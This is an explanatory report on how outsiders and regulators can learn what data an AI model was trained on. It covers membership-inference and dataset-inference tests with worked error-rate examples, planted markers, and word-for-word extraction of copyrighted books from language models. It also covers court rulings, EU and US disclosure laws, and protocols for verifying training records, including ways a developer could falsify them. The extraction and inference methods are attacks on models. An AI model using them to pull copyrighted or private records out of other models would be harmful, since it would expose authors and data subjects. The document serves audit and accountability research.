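Gradient methods need the model's weights and the training examples. TracIn also needs saved checkpoints, and unrolling methods need the order of the data and the optimizer's settings. Text matching works without the weights but needs the whole training set. For most commercial models, only the developer has all of this. Outside researchers can use these methods on open models like OLMo, whose developers have released the training data along with the weights.

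Hardware is becoming less of an obstacle. Liu and colleagues ran several attribution methods on a model with 110 billion weights, using four high-end graphics processors. Their speed test covered about 260,000 tokens of training data (512 sequences of 512 tokens). A training set of a trillion tokens is almost four million times larger, so a developer would have to narrow the search first or use a method that needs less computation.

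An auditor could also study a smaller model in place of the large one. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) argues that training data influence models consistently across scale. If that holds for the behaviour in dispute, the auditor could retrain a small model many times on different subsets of the data and directly observe how the behaviour changes. The auditor would still need the developer's training set, and some behaviours may not appear in a small model.

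A regulator that can compel disclosure could ask the developer to preserve the data, checkpoints and training log, run an agreed method, and test a sample of the method's predictions by retraining the model. An author or a loan applicant who can only query the model can, at most, look for statistical signs that a particular record was in the training data.

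## What a trained model reveals about its training data

People who cannot inspect a model's training data can try to infer its contents from the trained model. A former borrower might suspect that a lender trained its model on her old loan, or a novelist might suspect that a technology company trained a language model on her books. People might look for a single record, a whole collection such as a newspaper's archive, or an overall property of the data, such as the share of young borrowers or of German text. Even a successful inference would not show that a record influenced a particular output.

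### Testing for a single record

In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) studied how well membership inference can determine, with only query access to a model, whether a record was in its training data. They found that models trained through commercial services from Google and Amazon can be vulnerable to this attack. One dataset contained hospital discharge records, where membership alone reveals that someone was a patient.

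The tests work because models tend to fit their training examples better than other data. For a language model, the usual measure is the loss on a text, which is low when the model gives the text a high probability. But a model can also have a low loss on a text it has never seen, if the text is full of common phrases. Stronger tests therefore train reference models, some with the record and some without it. One of the strongest, the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), fits a bell curve to the losses in each group and calculates

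Λ = *p*(loss | record included) / *p*(loss | record left out)

Suppose the reference models trained on a text have an average loss of 2.0 on it and the others average 2.2, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in both groups. If the company's model has a loss of 1.9, Λ is about 2.7, which means that this loss is about 2.7 times as likely if the text was in the training data as if it was not.

The former borrower is unlikely to learn whether her loan was used to train the lender's model with two yes-or-no features. Thousands of borrowers may have had the same payment record and length of credit history, and no test can tell her loan from an identical one. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that tests often classify a record as part of the training data when it only resembles a record that is. A company accused in court could use this weakness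 to discredit an auditor's evidence.

### What a positive result means

The true-positive rate of a test is the share of members that it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members that it flags. Neither rate is the probability that a flagged record was in the training data. That probability also depends on how many of the candidate records were members to begin with. Consider a test with a true-positive rate of 20% and a false-positive rate of 1%, applied to 100,000 records:

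| | 1% were members | Half were members |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 1,000 | 50,000 |
| Members flagged | 200 | 10,000 |
| Non-members flagged | 990 | 500 |
| Chance that a flagged record was a member | 17% | 95% |

In general, if a share π of the candidates were members, the chance is

TPR × π / (TPR × π + FPR × (1 − π))

An outsider rarely knows π. The novelist may have good reason to think that the company copied a collection containing her book, and a positive result would then strengthen an already plausible claim. If someone tests thousands of texts without such a reason, most of the positive results may be false.

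A negative result is only weak evidence that a record was not in the training data. If half the candidate records were in the training data, a record that this test does not flag still has a 45% chance of having been in it.

The calculation is also sensitive to the false-positive rate. If the true rate is 5% instead of 1%, the chances in the table fall to 4% and 80%. Anyone who relies on a positive result therefore needs good evidence for the false-positive rate.

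### How well the tests work on language models

In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) measured how reliably a well-resourced tester could tell whether a text was in a model's training data. They trained more than 4,000 language models with between 10 million and 1 billion weights, on up to 50 million texts each. They chose the training data themselves, so they could check every answer. In their main experiments, LiRA used 128 reference models for each model under test, and doubling that number barely helped.

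The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen member of the training data gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5. For models trained in a single pass on a standard amount of data for their size, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699. Repetition made members easier to detect. When a model with 140 million weights was trained on the same data ten times, the AUC rose from 0.573 after the first pass to 0.797 after the last.

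Even the texts with the highest scores were often not members. Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA rated most likely to be in one model's training data, 713 were members and 287 were not. Half of all the candidates were members, so choosing 1,000 at random would have found about 500. LiRA's cut-off was about 2.5 times as likely to flag a member as a non-member, compared with 20 times for the test in the table above. If only 1% of the candidates had been members, a text flagged at the same cut-off would have had about a 2.4% chance of being one.

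The result for an individual text could also flip when the order of the training data changed. Texts seen late in training were generally easier to detect than those seen early, and long texts were often easier to detect than short ones.

A real outsider would probably do worse, because LiRA requires knowledge of how the company trained its model and enough money to train many similar models for reference. Cheaper tests that don't use reference models often do no better than guessing. But the largest model in these experiments had 1 billion weights, and current commercial models are much larger. When Hayes and colleagues kept the amount of data fixed, members were easier to detect in larger models. When they increased the data along with the model size, they found no steady trend. We therefore can't safely assume that the AUC would stay below 0.7 for every commercial model.

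### Why outsiders cannot establish the error rate

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) make a more fundamental objection in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*. To convince a judge, a claimant has to show that the test would rarely accuse an innocent developer. Zhang and colleagues argue that an outsider cannot show this for a large commercial model, however good the test becomes.

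In the thought experiment, a developer collects a dataset that includes the novelist's book, then flips a coin to decide whether to remove the book before training. The false-positive rate is the chance that the test flags the book as training data when it was removed. To measure this rate, the novelist would have to train many versions of the model without her book. She doesn't know the rest of the data or the training procedure, and she couldn't afford the computation.

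The usual substitute is to run the test on texts the model cannot have seen, such as books published after its training ended, and count how many the test flags. Zhang and colleagues give an example of how this can fail. Suppose half of all models trained without the novelist's book happened to have an unusually low loss on it, but no model had an unusually low loss on any other unseen book. A trial on other books would then give a false-positive rate of zero, although the rate for her book is 50%.

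Newer texts also differ from older ones in topic, style and the events they mention, so a test can appear to work when it only distinguishes old texts from new ones. Hayes and colleagues note that several earlier papers reported AUCs of about 0.8 on such comparisons, but that the same kinds of test often barely beat guessing once researchers remove the difference in dates.

Comparing texts published just before and just after the end of training reduces this problem, but the comparison doesn't cover older works. The developer may also have collected a given source years before the official end date, so the novelist could be testing for books the company never had, even if it trained on her earlier ones.

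### Pooling the evidence from a whole collection

Dataset inference tests many texts from one owner together, because a signal too weak to detect in one text may show up in the average. Suppose a model's loss is a tenth of a standard deviation lower on texts in its training data than on comparable texts. Nobody could detect this difference in a single article, but with 2,000 published articles and 2,000 that the publisher held back, the difference between the two averages would be more than three times its standard error, which is unlikely to be chance.

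Pooling also amplifies every other difference between the two groups. An author would naturally compare published articles with their own unpublished drafts, which are usually less polished. If editing alone lowered the loss by a tenth of a standard deviation, the result would look just as convincing as if the model had trained on the articles, and adding more articles would make the false conclusion look more certain.

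Zhang and colleagues identify a subtler problem, which is that publishing a text leads other people to write about it, so a model can learn about the text without training on it. If J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random, with "Leo Osborne" as likely as "Harry Potter", a model trained only on Wikipedia would still give the published Harry Potter version a higher probability. The Leo Osborne version is therefore a flawed comparison, even though chance alone decided which version she published. For the same reason, a model's ability to summarise a book is poor evidence that the book was in its training data.

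The objection applies less to obscure texts that nobody quotes or discusses, and only to outsiders. If the files still exist, a developer can search its own for a record, and a court that can order disclosure doesn't need a statistical test. Hayes and colleagues could measure false positives because they controlled the training data, so their results don't contradict Zhang and colleagues. A membership test might still help a court decide whether to order disclosure, since that decision requires less than proof.

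### Markers planted in advance

Zhang and colleagues accept evidence from records that their owner marked at random before publishing them. Suppose a publisher has 10,000 possible strings of meaningless characters, draws one at random and hides it in its web pages. The publisher later calculates a model's loss on all 10,000 strings and ranks them by loss. If the model never trained on the marked pages, the published string is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so it has a 1% chance of being among the 100 strings with the lowest loss.

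In general, if the publisher claims a match when its string is among the *k* lowest out of *N*, then

false-positive rate ≤ *k*/*N*

This bound holds for any model, including one that behaves strangely on certain strings, because at most *k* strings can be among a fixed model's *k* lowest and the publisher drew its string without regard to the model. Nobody has to retrain a model. The bound requires the draw to be truly random and the string not to affect other people's writing, so the string should be meaningless and hidden from ordinary readers.

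Markers do not help authors whose work is already in circulation. A developer may remove them, and a marker that appears only a few times may leave no detectable trace, so failing to find one does not show that the work was left out of training. The publisher also needs access to the model's probabilities, and should deposit a record of the draw with someone independent, because otherwise it could choose the string after seeing which one gave the best result.

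A publisher can also spread the mark through its wording. Software uses a secret random key to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, then chooses green words slightly more often. A model trained on enough of this text does the same. According to Zhang and colleagues, this watermark is detectable with a low false-positive rate even if only 5% of the training text carries it. However, few novelists would let software choose their words, and 5% of a large language model's training data is an enormous amount of text.

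### Word-for-word reproduction

If a model produces a long passage from a book, the most likely explanation is that it saw the passage in training. Zhang and colleagues apply the same statistical framework to this inference. If a tester tries *P* prompts and *U* different outputs would be about equally plausible, a model that never saw the passage has at most roughly a *P*/*U* chance of producing it. With a thousand prompts and a trillion plausible outputs, that is one in a billion. Nobody can count the plausible outputs exactly, but their number grows very quickly with the length of the passage. Continuing "1 2 3 4" with "5 6 7 8" does not show that a model saw that sequence in training, because hardly any other continuation is plausible.

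Researchers usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words. Even if a model gave every correct token a probability of 90%, it would produce 50 of them in a row only 0.5% of the time.

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) applied this standard to 200 books and 14 models with public weights. It calculated how likely each model was to reproduce 50-token passages exactly. The table shows how much of two books lies in passages that a model would reproduce at least once in a hundred attempts. All three models in the table had trained on Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that includes both titles.

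| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 0.38% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 0.27% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.34% |

Most of the models had memorised very little of most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorised much more of several popular titles. Given a prompt of a few words, it generated a nearly exact copy of the whole first *Harry Potter* book. In a random sample from Books3, it had memorised only about 0.6% of the passages. A company could truthfully cite this low average even though its model contains almost all of one author's novel.

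A model's failure to reproduce a book does not show that the developer left the book out of the training data. All three models were trained on *Sandman Slim*, yet hardly any of it can be recovered from them. Reproduction and membership tests can also give different results for the same text. None of the 713 texts that LiRA, a membership test, correctly identified as training data could be extracted with any meaningful probability. Hayes and colleagues estimate that even the easiest would take more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

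Cooper and colleagues checked for false positives by testing Llama 3.1 on four books published after its training data ended. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage counted as memorised. For one novel, the model gave each of the remaining passages a probability below one in a quadrillion. They also tested Phi 4, a model whose developer had not trained it on whole copyrighted books. It reproduced a few passages from one such book, but these were quotations from sources such as the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama. A match therefore shows that the passage was in the training data, but not that the company copied it from the claimant's book.

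Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, later recovered long parts of copyrighted books from four commercial models.

Counting weaker matches can produce higher figures. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a 2026 paper, reported that models given additional training could reproduce up to 85–90% of a copyrighted book. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, objects that this figure includes matches as short as five words, pooled from a hundred times as much generated text as the book contains. The prompts also included detailed summaries of the passages, so a model could have rebuilt some phrases from words in the prompt. For 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* reported coverage of 20–51% of the book, although no single output contained a match longer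 than 20 words to the passage summarized in its prompt.

Cooper helped to develop a competing measure, but the objection can be checked. The paper could have run the same procedure on books published after the models' training and subtracted any matches it found, but it did not. Its longest matches, of up to about 460 words, are still good evidence of memorisation, as Cooper accepts. People preparing lawsuits have asked Cooper about citing the paper, and the long matches would be safer to cite than the percentages.

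### What courts have made of it

In the American cases about training, the companies concede that their training data contained copies of the works and argue that using them was lawful, so courts have mostly not had to decide whether a work was in the data, which is the question membership tests address. Reproduced passages matter more when a claimant argues that the model itself contains a copy. If it does, distributing the model could infringe copyright even if nobody prompts it for the work, and a court might order the company to destroy the model.

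*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) describes two European rulings from 2025 with opposite results. A Munich court held that ChatGPT contained a copy of song lyrics that had appeared in its outputs. That ruling was under appeal in January 2026. The High Court in London held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not itself an infringing copy of photographs owned by the agency Getty Images. The cases involved different laws and different kinds of model, so the courts did not directly disagree about the same evidence.

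By August 2026, American courts had rejected claims that a model is automatically a derivative of everything it trained on, but had not decided whether a model contains copies of the works it has memorised. Lemley and Cooper expect courts to find a copy only where a work is easy to extract. Lemley has represented AI companies in several of the cases, although he had no clients in July 2026.

On that approach, a court would have to decide how easily a model must reproduce a passage for it to count. About 91% of *Harry Potter* lies in passages that Llama 3.1 70B would reproduce at least once in a hundred attempts, but only 43% is in passages it would reproduce at least half the time. The court would also have to look at each book separately. Richard Kadrey, who wrote *Sandman Slim*, sued Meta, which developed the Llama models, but he could hardly rely on what those models had memorised from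 *Harry Potter*. Cooper and colleagues conclude that class actions, which require the members to have common claims, are a poor fit for claims about memorisation.

### Estimating the mix of data

Property inference means trying to estimate an aggregate property of a model's training data, such as the share of young borrowers in a lender's data. In principle, a tester can train models on datasets with different shares and see which behave most like the lender's model. This could alert a regulator to a group that the lender had hardly any data about.

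However, different datasets can produce the same model. Suppose the lender's score is simply the percentage of past borrowers with the same features who defaulted. A score of 70 could come from 7 defaults among 10 loans or from 700 among 1,000. The regulator would care which it was but could not tell from the score.

For language models, the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, can provide better evidence. Developers often publish it even when they keep the model's weights secret. A common type starts with single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token. It stores the merges in order, so the list ranks the pairs by how common they were in the tokenizer's own training text.

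Suppose that text contained only two languages. Pair A makes up 3% of all pairs in the first language and 1% in the second, while pair B makes up 1% in the first and 2% in the second. If a share *s* of the text was in the first language, the overall percentages are

A: 3*s* + 1 × (1 − *s*) = 1 + 2*s*

B: 1*s* + 2 × (1 − *s*) = 2 − *s*

If the tokenizer merged A before B, then 1 + 2*s* was at least as large as 2 − *s*, so the first language made up at least a third of the text. Each merge adds another inequality, and thousands of them can narrow the range of possible shares considerably. Hayase and colleagues developed a method that uses these inequalities to estimate the mix of languages and other sources in a tokenizer's training data.

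Such estimates need sample text for each category, and omitting a category will distort the estimates for the others. They also describe the text used to train the tokenizer, which may differ from the text used to train the model. If a company adopts another developer's tokenizer, the estimates reveal nothing about the company's own data.

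## How the data were collected

Suppose two lenders have the same file of 10,000 past loans. The first got it from a bank that asked every borrower for permission, and the second from a broker who copied it without asking anyone. If both lenders train the same kind of model with the same settings, they both get the table of four scores that led to the applicant's refusal, so nobody can tell from either model whether the borrowers gave permission.

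### What the model cannot show

Training computes a model's weights θ from the data *D*, using a training procedure *A* and some random choices *r*:

θ = *A*(*D*, *r*)

This formula does not include how the company obtained the data. If two collection methods produce the same *D*, they also produce the same θ for any given *r*, so a test that examines only the model must give the same result for both. A test that flags 90% of models trained on data taken without consent will also flag 90% of models trained on the same data taken with consent. Full access to the weights and a copy of the training data would not change this, because the data are identical in both cases.

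The data also may not show who was paid, under what conditions they were labelled, or how they were sampled. A novel contains the same words whether a company licensed it or downloaded a pirated copy. A well-paid worker and a badly paid one may give a picture the same label. A file of 10,000 loans may not show whether it contains every loan the bank made in a year or only those an employee chose.

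The argument assumes identical data, but in practice the method of collection often changes the data and so leaves a trace.

One kind of trace is a marker record, such as an invented borrower that a credit bureau could add to its files. If that record appears in a lender's training data, at least some of the data came from the bureau, directly or through someone else. This does not show whether the lender paid for the data or whether a reseller had the right to sell them.

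Other traces are accidental. The newsgroup classifier that relied on "Posting" and "Host" had picked up words that identify the source of its training data. An image generator that draws a photo agency's watermark has probably learned from the previews that the agency shows to people who have not paid, since customers normally receive clean copies. This is some evidence that whoever collected the watermarked pictures did not pay for them, but it is not evidence about the other pictures in the training data.

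A skewed sample can also suggest how the data were selected. Lenders normally learn whether a borrower repays only if they grant the loan, so their training data tend to leave out the people they refused. But the same skew can have several causes. If a dataset contains hardly any borrowers under 25, the lender may have excluded them, they may have withheld consent, or the lender may have had few young customers. As the previous section explained, an outsider may not even detect the skew from the model.

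### Datasheets and model cards

Anyone who wants to know more needs records that people made at the time. Gebru and colleagues proposed a standard form for them in *Datasheets for Datasets*, which they first circulated in 2018. Manufacturers of electronic components supply a datasheet with each part, and Gebru and colleagues wanted the creators of datasets to do the same. Their questions run from the reasons for creating a dataset to its later maintenance. Here are some of the subjects they cover, with records that a lender could keep to support its answers:

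| Subject | What the datasheet asks | Supporting records |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Who created the dataset, why, and with whose money? | Project plans, contracts |
| Sampling | Is this everything or a sample, and how did the creators choose it? | Selection code, counts before and after |
| Consent | Did people know about the collection and agree to it? Can they withdraw? | The wording they saw, their dated replies |
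| Labour | Who collected and labelled the data, and what were they paid? | Instructions to workers, payroll |
| Exclusions | What is missing, and what did the creators remove? | Filtering code, deletion logs |

Without such records, a datasheet is only the creators' own account, and they may have written it long after the event.

Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). A model card describes a trained model rather than a dataset, and covers the model's intended uses and how well it performs for different groups of people. Mitchell and colleagues asked companies that couldn't fully describe their training data to give at least the distribution of relevant groups in it. A lender could therefore learn from a good model card that a model is less accurate for people with short credit histories, without learning where the loan records came from.

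Both documents began as voluntary proposals, and many developers skip them. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) cites an analysis of documentation on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets. Only 44.2% of the models in that analysis had a model card.

### The European summary

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. The European Commission's AI Office issued a six-page template for this summary in July 2025. Blankvoort and colleagues describe its three parts. The first identifies the provider and the model and gives the types of data. The second lists the sources under separate headings for public datasets, private datasets, scraped websites, users' data and synthetic data generated by other models.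 The third covers how the provider respected limits on text and data mining and removed illegal content.

Under the Act's preamble, the summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed". A publisher may learn from it that a company scraped news websites, but not necessarily whether the company copied a particular article. The summary's headings do not cover what the people who labelled the data were paid. The duty applies only to general-purpose models, so it does not cover a lender's scoring model.

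Providers of new models have had to publish summaries since 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce this until a year later. Providers of models already on the market by August 2025 have until 2 August 2027. The AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

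The European Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that some went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries nor taken part in informal talks about compliance. These companies have to supply the summaries and explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. The Commission may follow a request with formal proceedings.

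### California and Colorado

California's law, known as AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers generative AI systems released since 2022. Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their datasets that addresses twelve topics. The list in California Civil Code's *Civil Code section 3111* includes:

- the sources or owners of the datasets,
- the number of data points, which may be a range,
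- whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets,
- whether they contain personal information or material protected by copyright, trademark or patent,
- when the developer collected the data and first used them.

A developer has to state whether it bought or licensed data, but the list does not require it to disclose how much it paid or whether the people described in the data consented. Crowell & Moring's *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* points out that the law also does not define "high-level". An earlier version of the bill required a description of each dataset. The law firm Ervin Cohen & Jessup asks whether a developer could now comply with a list of sources that does not indicate which dataset came from which source. The public would learn very little from such a list.

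The disclosures so far are broad. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) describes how OpenAI groups the data for all its systems into public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, which it began collecting around 2018. An illustrator could not tell from this whether OpenAI had used one of her drawings.

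Elon Musk's company xAI has sued to block the law, arguing that it compels speech in breach of the First Amendment, is too vague, and would take xAI's property without compensation by making it publish trade secrets. The state replies that the summaries are factual information about a product and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to reveal. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues. According to Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator*, he accepted that training datasets could be trade secrets, but found that xAI had not shown how its own differed from its competitors' in ways that deserve protection.

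xAI appealed. At a hearing on 18 November 2026, the appeal judges appeared sceptical of its case, as Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reports. One of them nevertheless asked the state's lawyer where its power to demand information would end. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, so the law remained in force. The ruling could matter beyond California, because legal experts fear that it might undermine other transparency laws, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*.

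Colorado's law comes closer to the loan case. From 1 January 2027, developers of systems that materially influence consequential decisions must give the organisations that use them technical documentation, including the categories of training data and the system's known limitations. A company that sells a scoring model to a lender might describe the training data as "credit bureau records and past loan outcomes". The lender would then know what kind of data the model was trained on, but not whose records they were or how the company obtained them. The applicant would not receive this documentation.

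Developers must keep compliance records for at least three years, which could help an investigator later. For now, a court order prevents Colorado's attorney general from starting investigations or other enforcement. According to Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026), the order lasts until 14 days after the court rules on a forthcoming request to suspend the law. The order does not invalidate the law.

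### How much companies disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores large developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose. The average fell from 58 in the 2024 edition to about 40 in the 2025 edition. The 2025 edition changed the indicators and included new companies, so the fall does not necessarily mean that companies became more secretive. In 2025, IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. Training data were among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

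In January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues searched for the EU summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI and found none. Enforcement had not yet begun, and these companies may have published summaries since. The search did find four summaries from smaller developers, and a document for Microsoft's Phi-4 that had a similar structure but was not presented as the required summary.

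Each document was scored on up to 242 points, with more weight given to important points. Transparency here means the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and usefulness means people can access and understand it.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 93% | 97% |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash | 88% | 71% |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87% | 95% |
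| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 83% | 86% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33% | 25% |

The Phi-4 document answered a question about the use of public data with "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". It left out the section on users' data.

The good scores show that a small developer can complete the template, but not that the answers are true. The evaluators read and scored the documents, and their procedure did not include comparing them with the training data. They also left out questions that did not apply. Bria AI stated that it used only licensed data, so most of the questions about other sources did not apply to it. A company that falsely gave the same answer could score equally well.

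A summary can also score highly without covering everything the model learned from. Hugging Face built SmolLM3 on an earlier model, but SmolLM3's summary did not describe the earlier model's data. Blankvoort and colleagues were unsure whether the Act required this and did not deduct points for the omission.

### Checking a company's account

A forum can question an implausible account of the training data without having seen the data. In a copyright case, Meta disclosed that the magazines it had used to train its AI were nine issues spread over 17 years. The judge found it "rather fanciful" that there were only nine, according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*. Such doubts can justify an order to disclose more, but they don't show how many issues Meta used.

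An auditor can also trace a dataset's licence back to its source. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers and lawyers, did this for more than 1,800 text datasets in an audit published in 2023, and found that popular hosting sites omitted licences in over 70% of cases and had error rates of over 50%. A developer could rely in good faith on a licence label that was wrong. Tracing a licence establishes what terms the dataset's creator set, but not whether the creator had the right to set them. For example, someone could copy a thousand news articles into a file and attach a permissive licence without owning any of the articles.

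Signed provenance records make it harder to alter such information later. Under the C2PA standard, which a group of technology and media companies developed, a camera or editing program attaches a record of a file's origin and changes and signs it with a secret key. Anyone can verify that the holder of the key signed the record and that nobody has changed the file since. But a photographer can still sign a false claim about consent. A missing record proves little, because websites often remove these records from uploaded files.

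### Proving which data a model was trained on

None of these checks shows that the documented data are the data the company used. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines a "proof of training data" as any protocol that lets a developer convince a verifier of which data produced a set of weights. The developer has to prepare for such a proof before training begins.

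These protocols use hashes, which are short codes calculated from files. Changing one character of a file changes its hash, and in practice nobody can construct a second file with the same hash. A lender can therefore commit to a training file by giving a regulator the file's hash. The regulator learns nothing about the contents, but the lender can't later substitute a different file without being caught.

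In a design from *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the developer saves its training code, the sequence of the data and periodic checkpoints of the weights, and gives the verifier hashes of them. The checks then run on a computing cluster that both sides have to trust and that cannot communicate with the outside world or store anything permanently. The verifier learns only whether the developer passed.

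The most direct check is to repeat part of the training. The verifier starts from one checkpoint, trains on the declared data and sees whether the result is close enough to the next checkpoint. Repeating everything would take as much computation as the original training, so the verifier has to choose which parts to repeat. The starting point also matters. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposes a public trust to supply training data, warns that a developer could train on privately scraped data before starting its official record.

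Choi and colleagues developed a test based on a model's tendency to fit recently seen examples unusually well. If the developer did use a batch of loans just before a checkpoint, as it claims, the model at that checkpoint should do better on those loans than it otherwise would. Choi and colleagues also have the developer commit in advance to the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training, so that the developer can't pick a convenient one afterwards.

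This test can expose a developer that falsely claims to have used certain data. It is much worse at detecting undeclared data, because a model can show the expected signs for every declared batch and still have learned from others. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) adds that the protocol does not work if the developer doesn't know all the data before training. It therefore can't be used for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts.

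In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) address undeclared data by recording every update to the weights. For each update, their software stores a hash of the data batch and compact fingerprints of the weights before and after. The fingerprint after one update must match the fingerprint before the next, which makes it hard to insert an unrecorded update between them. The software also links each record to the one before it, so editing an old record breaks the link. It then repeats a random selection of updates, 1% in the main tests, to check that the declared data produce the recorded result.

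Suppose a developer gives false data for *k* updates, and the software checks each update independently with probability *p*. The chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

With *p* = 1%, the chance of detection is 63% for 100 false updates and over 99% for 500. The method is therefore likely to catch a developer that uses undeclared data throughout training. Liu and Sharma spread the undeclared data evenly in their tests and report that detection was nearly certain when there was enough of it to corrupt a model's behaviour.

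The novelist has less reason to be reassured. Large models typically process millions of tokens in one update, so her whole book could fit into a single batch. If the developer falsified only the record of that batch, the false record would have a 99% chance of going undetected under this formula. Checking more updates would reduce this chance but take more computation. If the developer instead trained on a paraphrase of the book and declared it honestly, a search for the book's exact text would find nothing.

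Liu and Sharma tested models with 100 million to 2 billion weights, far fewer than commercial language models have. By their own measurements, the method increased training time by up to 19% and memory use by up to 11% for the largest. The fast version depends on a disguised program that runs on the developer's computers, and they assume that the developer cannot copy, alter or imitate it without breaking the record. A company with skilled engineers and a lot to hide might try to do so. Purely cryptographic proofs would not need this assumption, but Liu and Sharma consider existing ones usually too slow.

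Even a perfect proof of which data a model was trained on does not show how those data were collected. A loan record, for example, has the same hash whether or not the borrower agreed to its use. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists as unsolved the problem of checking whether a developer used licensed data correctly, and *Training Witnesses* offers no method for doing so.

A proof of training data would, however, give a regulator a reliable list of loans to check against the paperwork. The regulator could draw 300 loans at random from the list and ask the lender for each borrower's consent form. If at least 1% of the borrowers had not consented, the chance that all 300 in the sample had consented would be at most about 5%. The lender could have forged the forms, so the regulator should also contact some of the borrowers.

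## What mechanistic interpretability adds

Mechanistic interpretability tries to find out what a model computes between input and output, such as how a lender's model turns an application into a score. Records can show where the lender's data came from, and queries can show how the model treats particular applications, but neither shows this computation. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey the field in *Understanding AI from the Inside* and name the field's goals as evaluating, predicting and controlling a network's behaviour.

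A complete and verified account of a model's computation would help accountability by revealing influences that nobody had thought to test for. Without such an account, an investigator has to suspect that postcode might affect a score before testing whether it does. Researchers are a long way from a complete account of any large language model, so a forum has to judge how much a partial one can establish.

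### Two networks with the same scores

A tiny neural network can compute the lender's table. Here are two such networks, each with one internal unit, where *m* and *h* again stand for missed payments and a short credit history:

Network A: *a* = max(0, *m* + *h* − 1), score = 20 + 10*m* + 10*h* + 30*a*

Network B: *b* = max(0, 1 − *m* − *h*), score = −10 + 40*m* + 40*h* + 30*b*

Both networks produce the scores 20, 30, 30 and 70. They agree for every possible value of *m* and *h*, so no one can tell them apart by querying them. But their weights show that the unit in network A switches on only for applicants with both problems, while the unit in network B switches on only for applicants with neither.

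An investigator with the weights can also intervene by running the network on a case, overwriting an internal value and observing the output. If she sets *a* to 0 in network A for the refused applicant, the score falls from 70 to 40 and the lender would approve the loan. Network A's refusal therefore depends on the unit that detects the combination. In network B, the unit is already at 0 for this applicant, so the same intervention changes nothing.

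If two networks make the same decision about every applicant, an applicant gains nothing from learning which one the lender uses. An explanation of a model's internal computation becomes valuable when the model has too many possible inputs to test and the explanation correctly predicts the model's output on untested ones.

### Sparse autoencoders

The values that a network computes internally for a given input are its activations. In a large language model, they rarely match concepts one to one. Most neurons respond to several unrelated things, probably in part because the network represents more concepts than it has neurons and has to spread each concept over many of them. Two neurons are enough for three concepts if each concept has its own direction:

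(1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87)

Activations of (2, 0) could then mean that the first concept is present with strength 2. But the second and third concepts, each with strength −2, would also add up to (2, 0). Researchers rule out the second reading by assuming that strengths are never negative and that only a few concepts are active at once.

A sparse autoencoder looks for directions that fit these assumptions. It is a small network that researchers train on the activations of the large one. Its first half converts the activations *x* into a much longer list *z* of non-negative numbers, most of them zero. Its second half tries to rebuild the activations from that list, giving *x̂*. Training minimises

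‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ *zᵢ*

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises lists with many or large entries, and λ sets the balance between the two. A larger λ gives shorter lists that are easier to read but usually leave out more of the activations. Each position in the list is called a latent. Many papers use "feature", but "latent" avoids confusion with a model's inputs, which are also called features.

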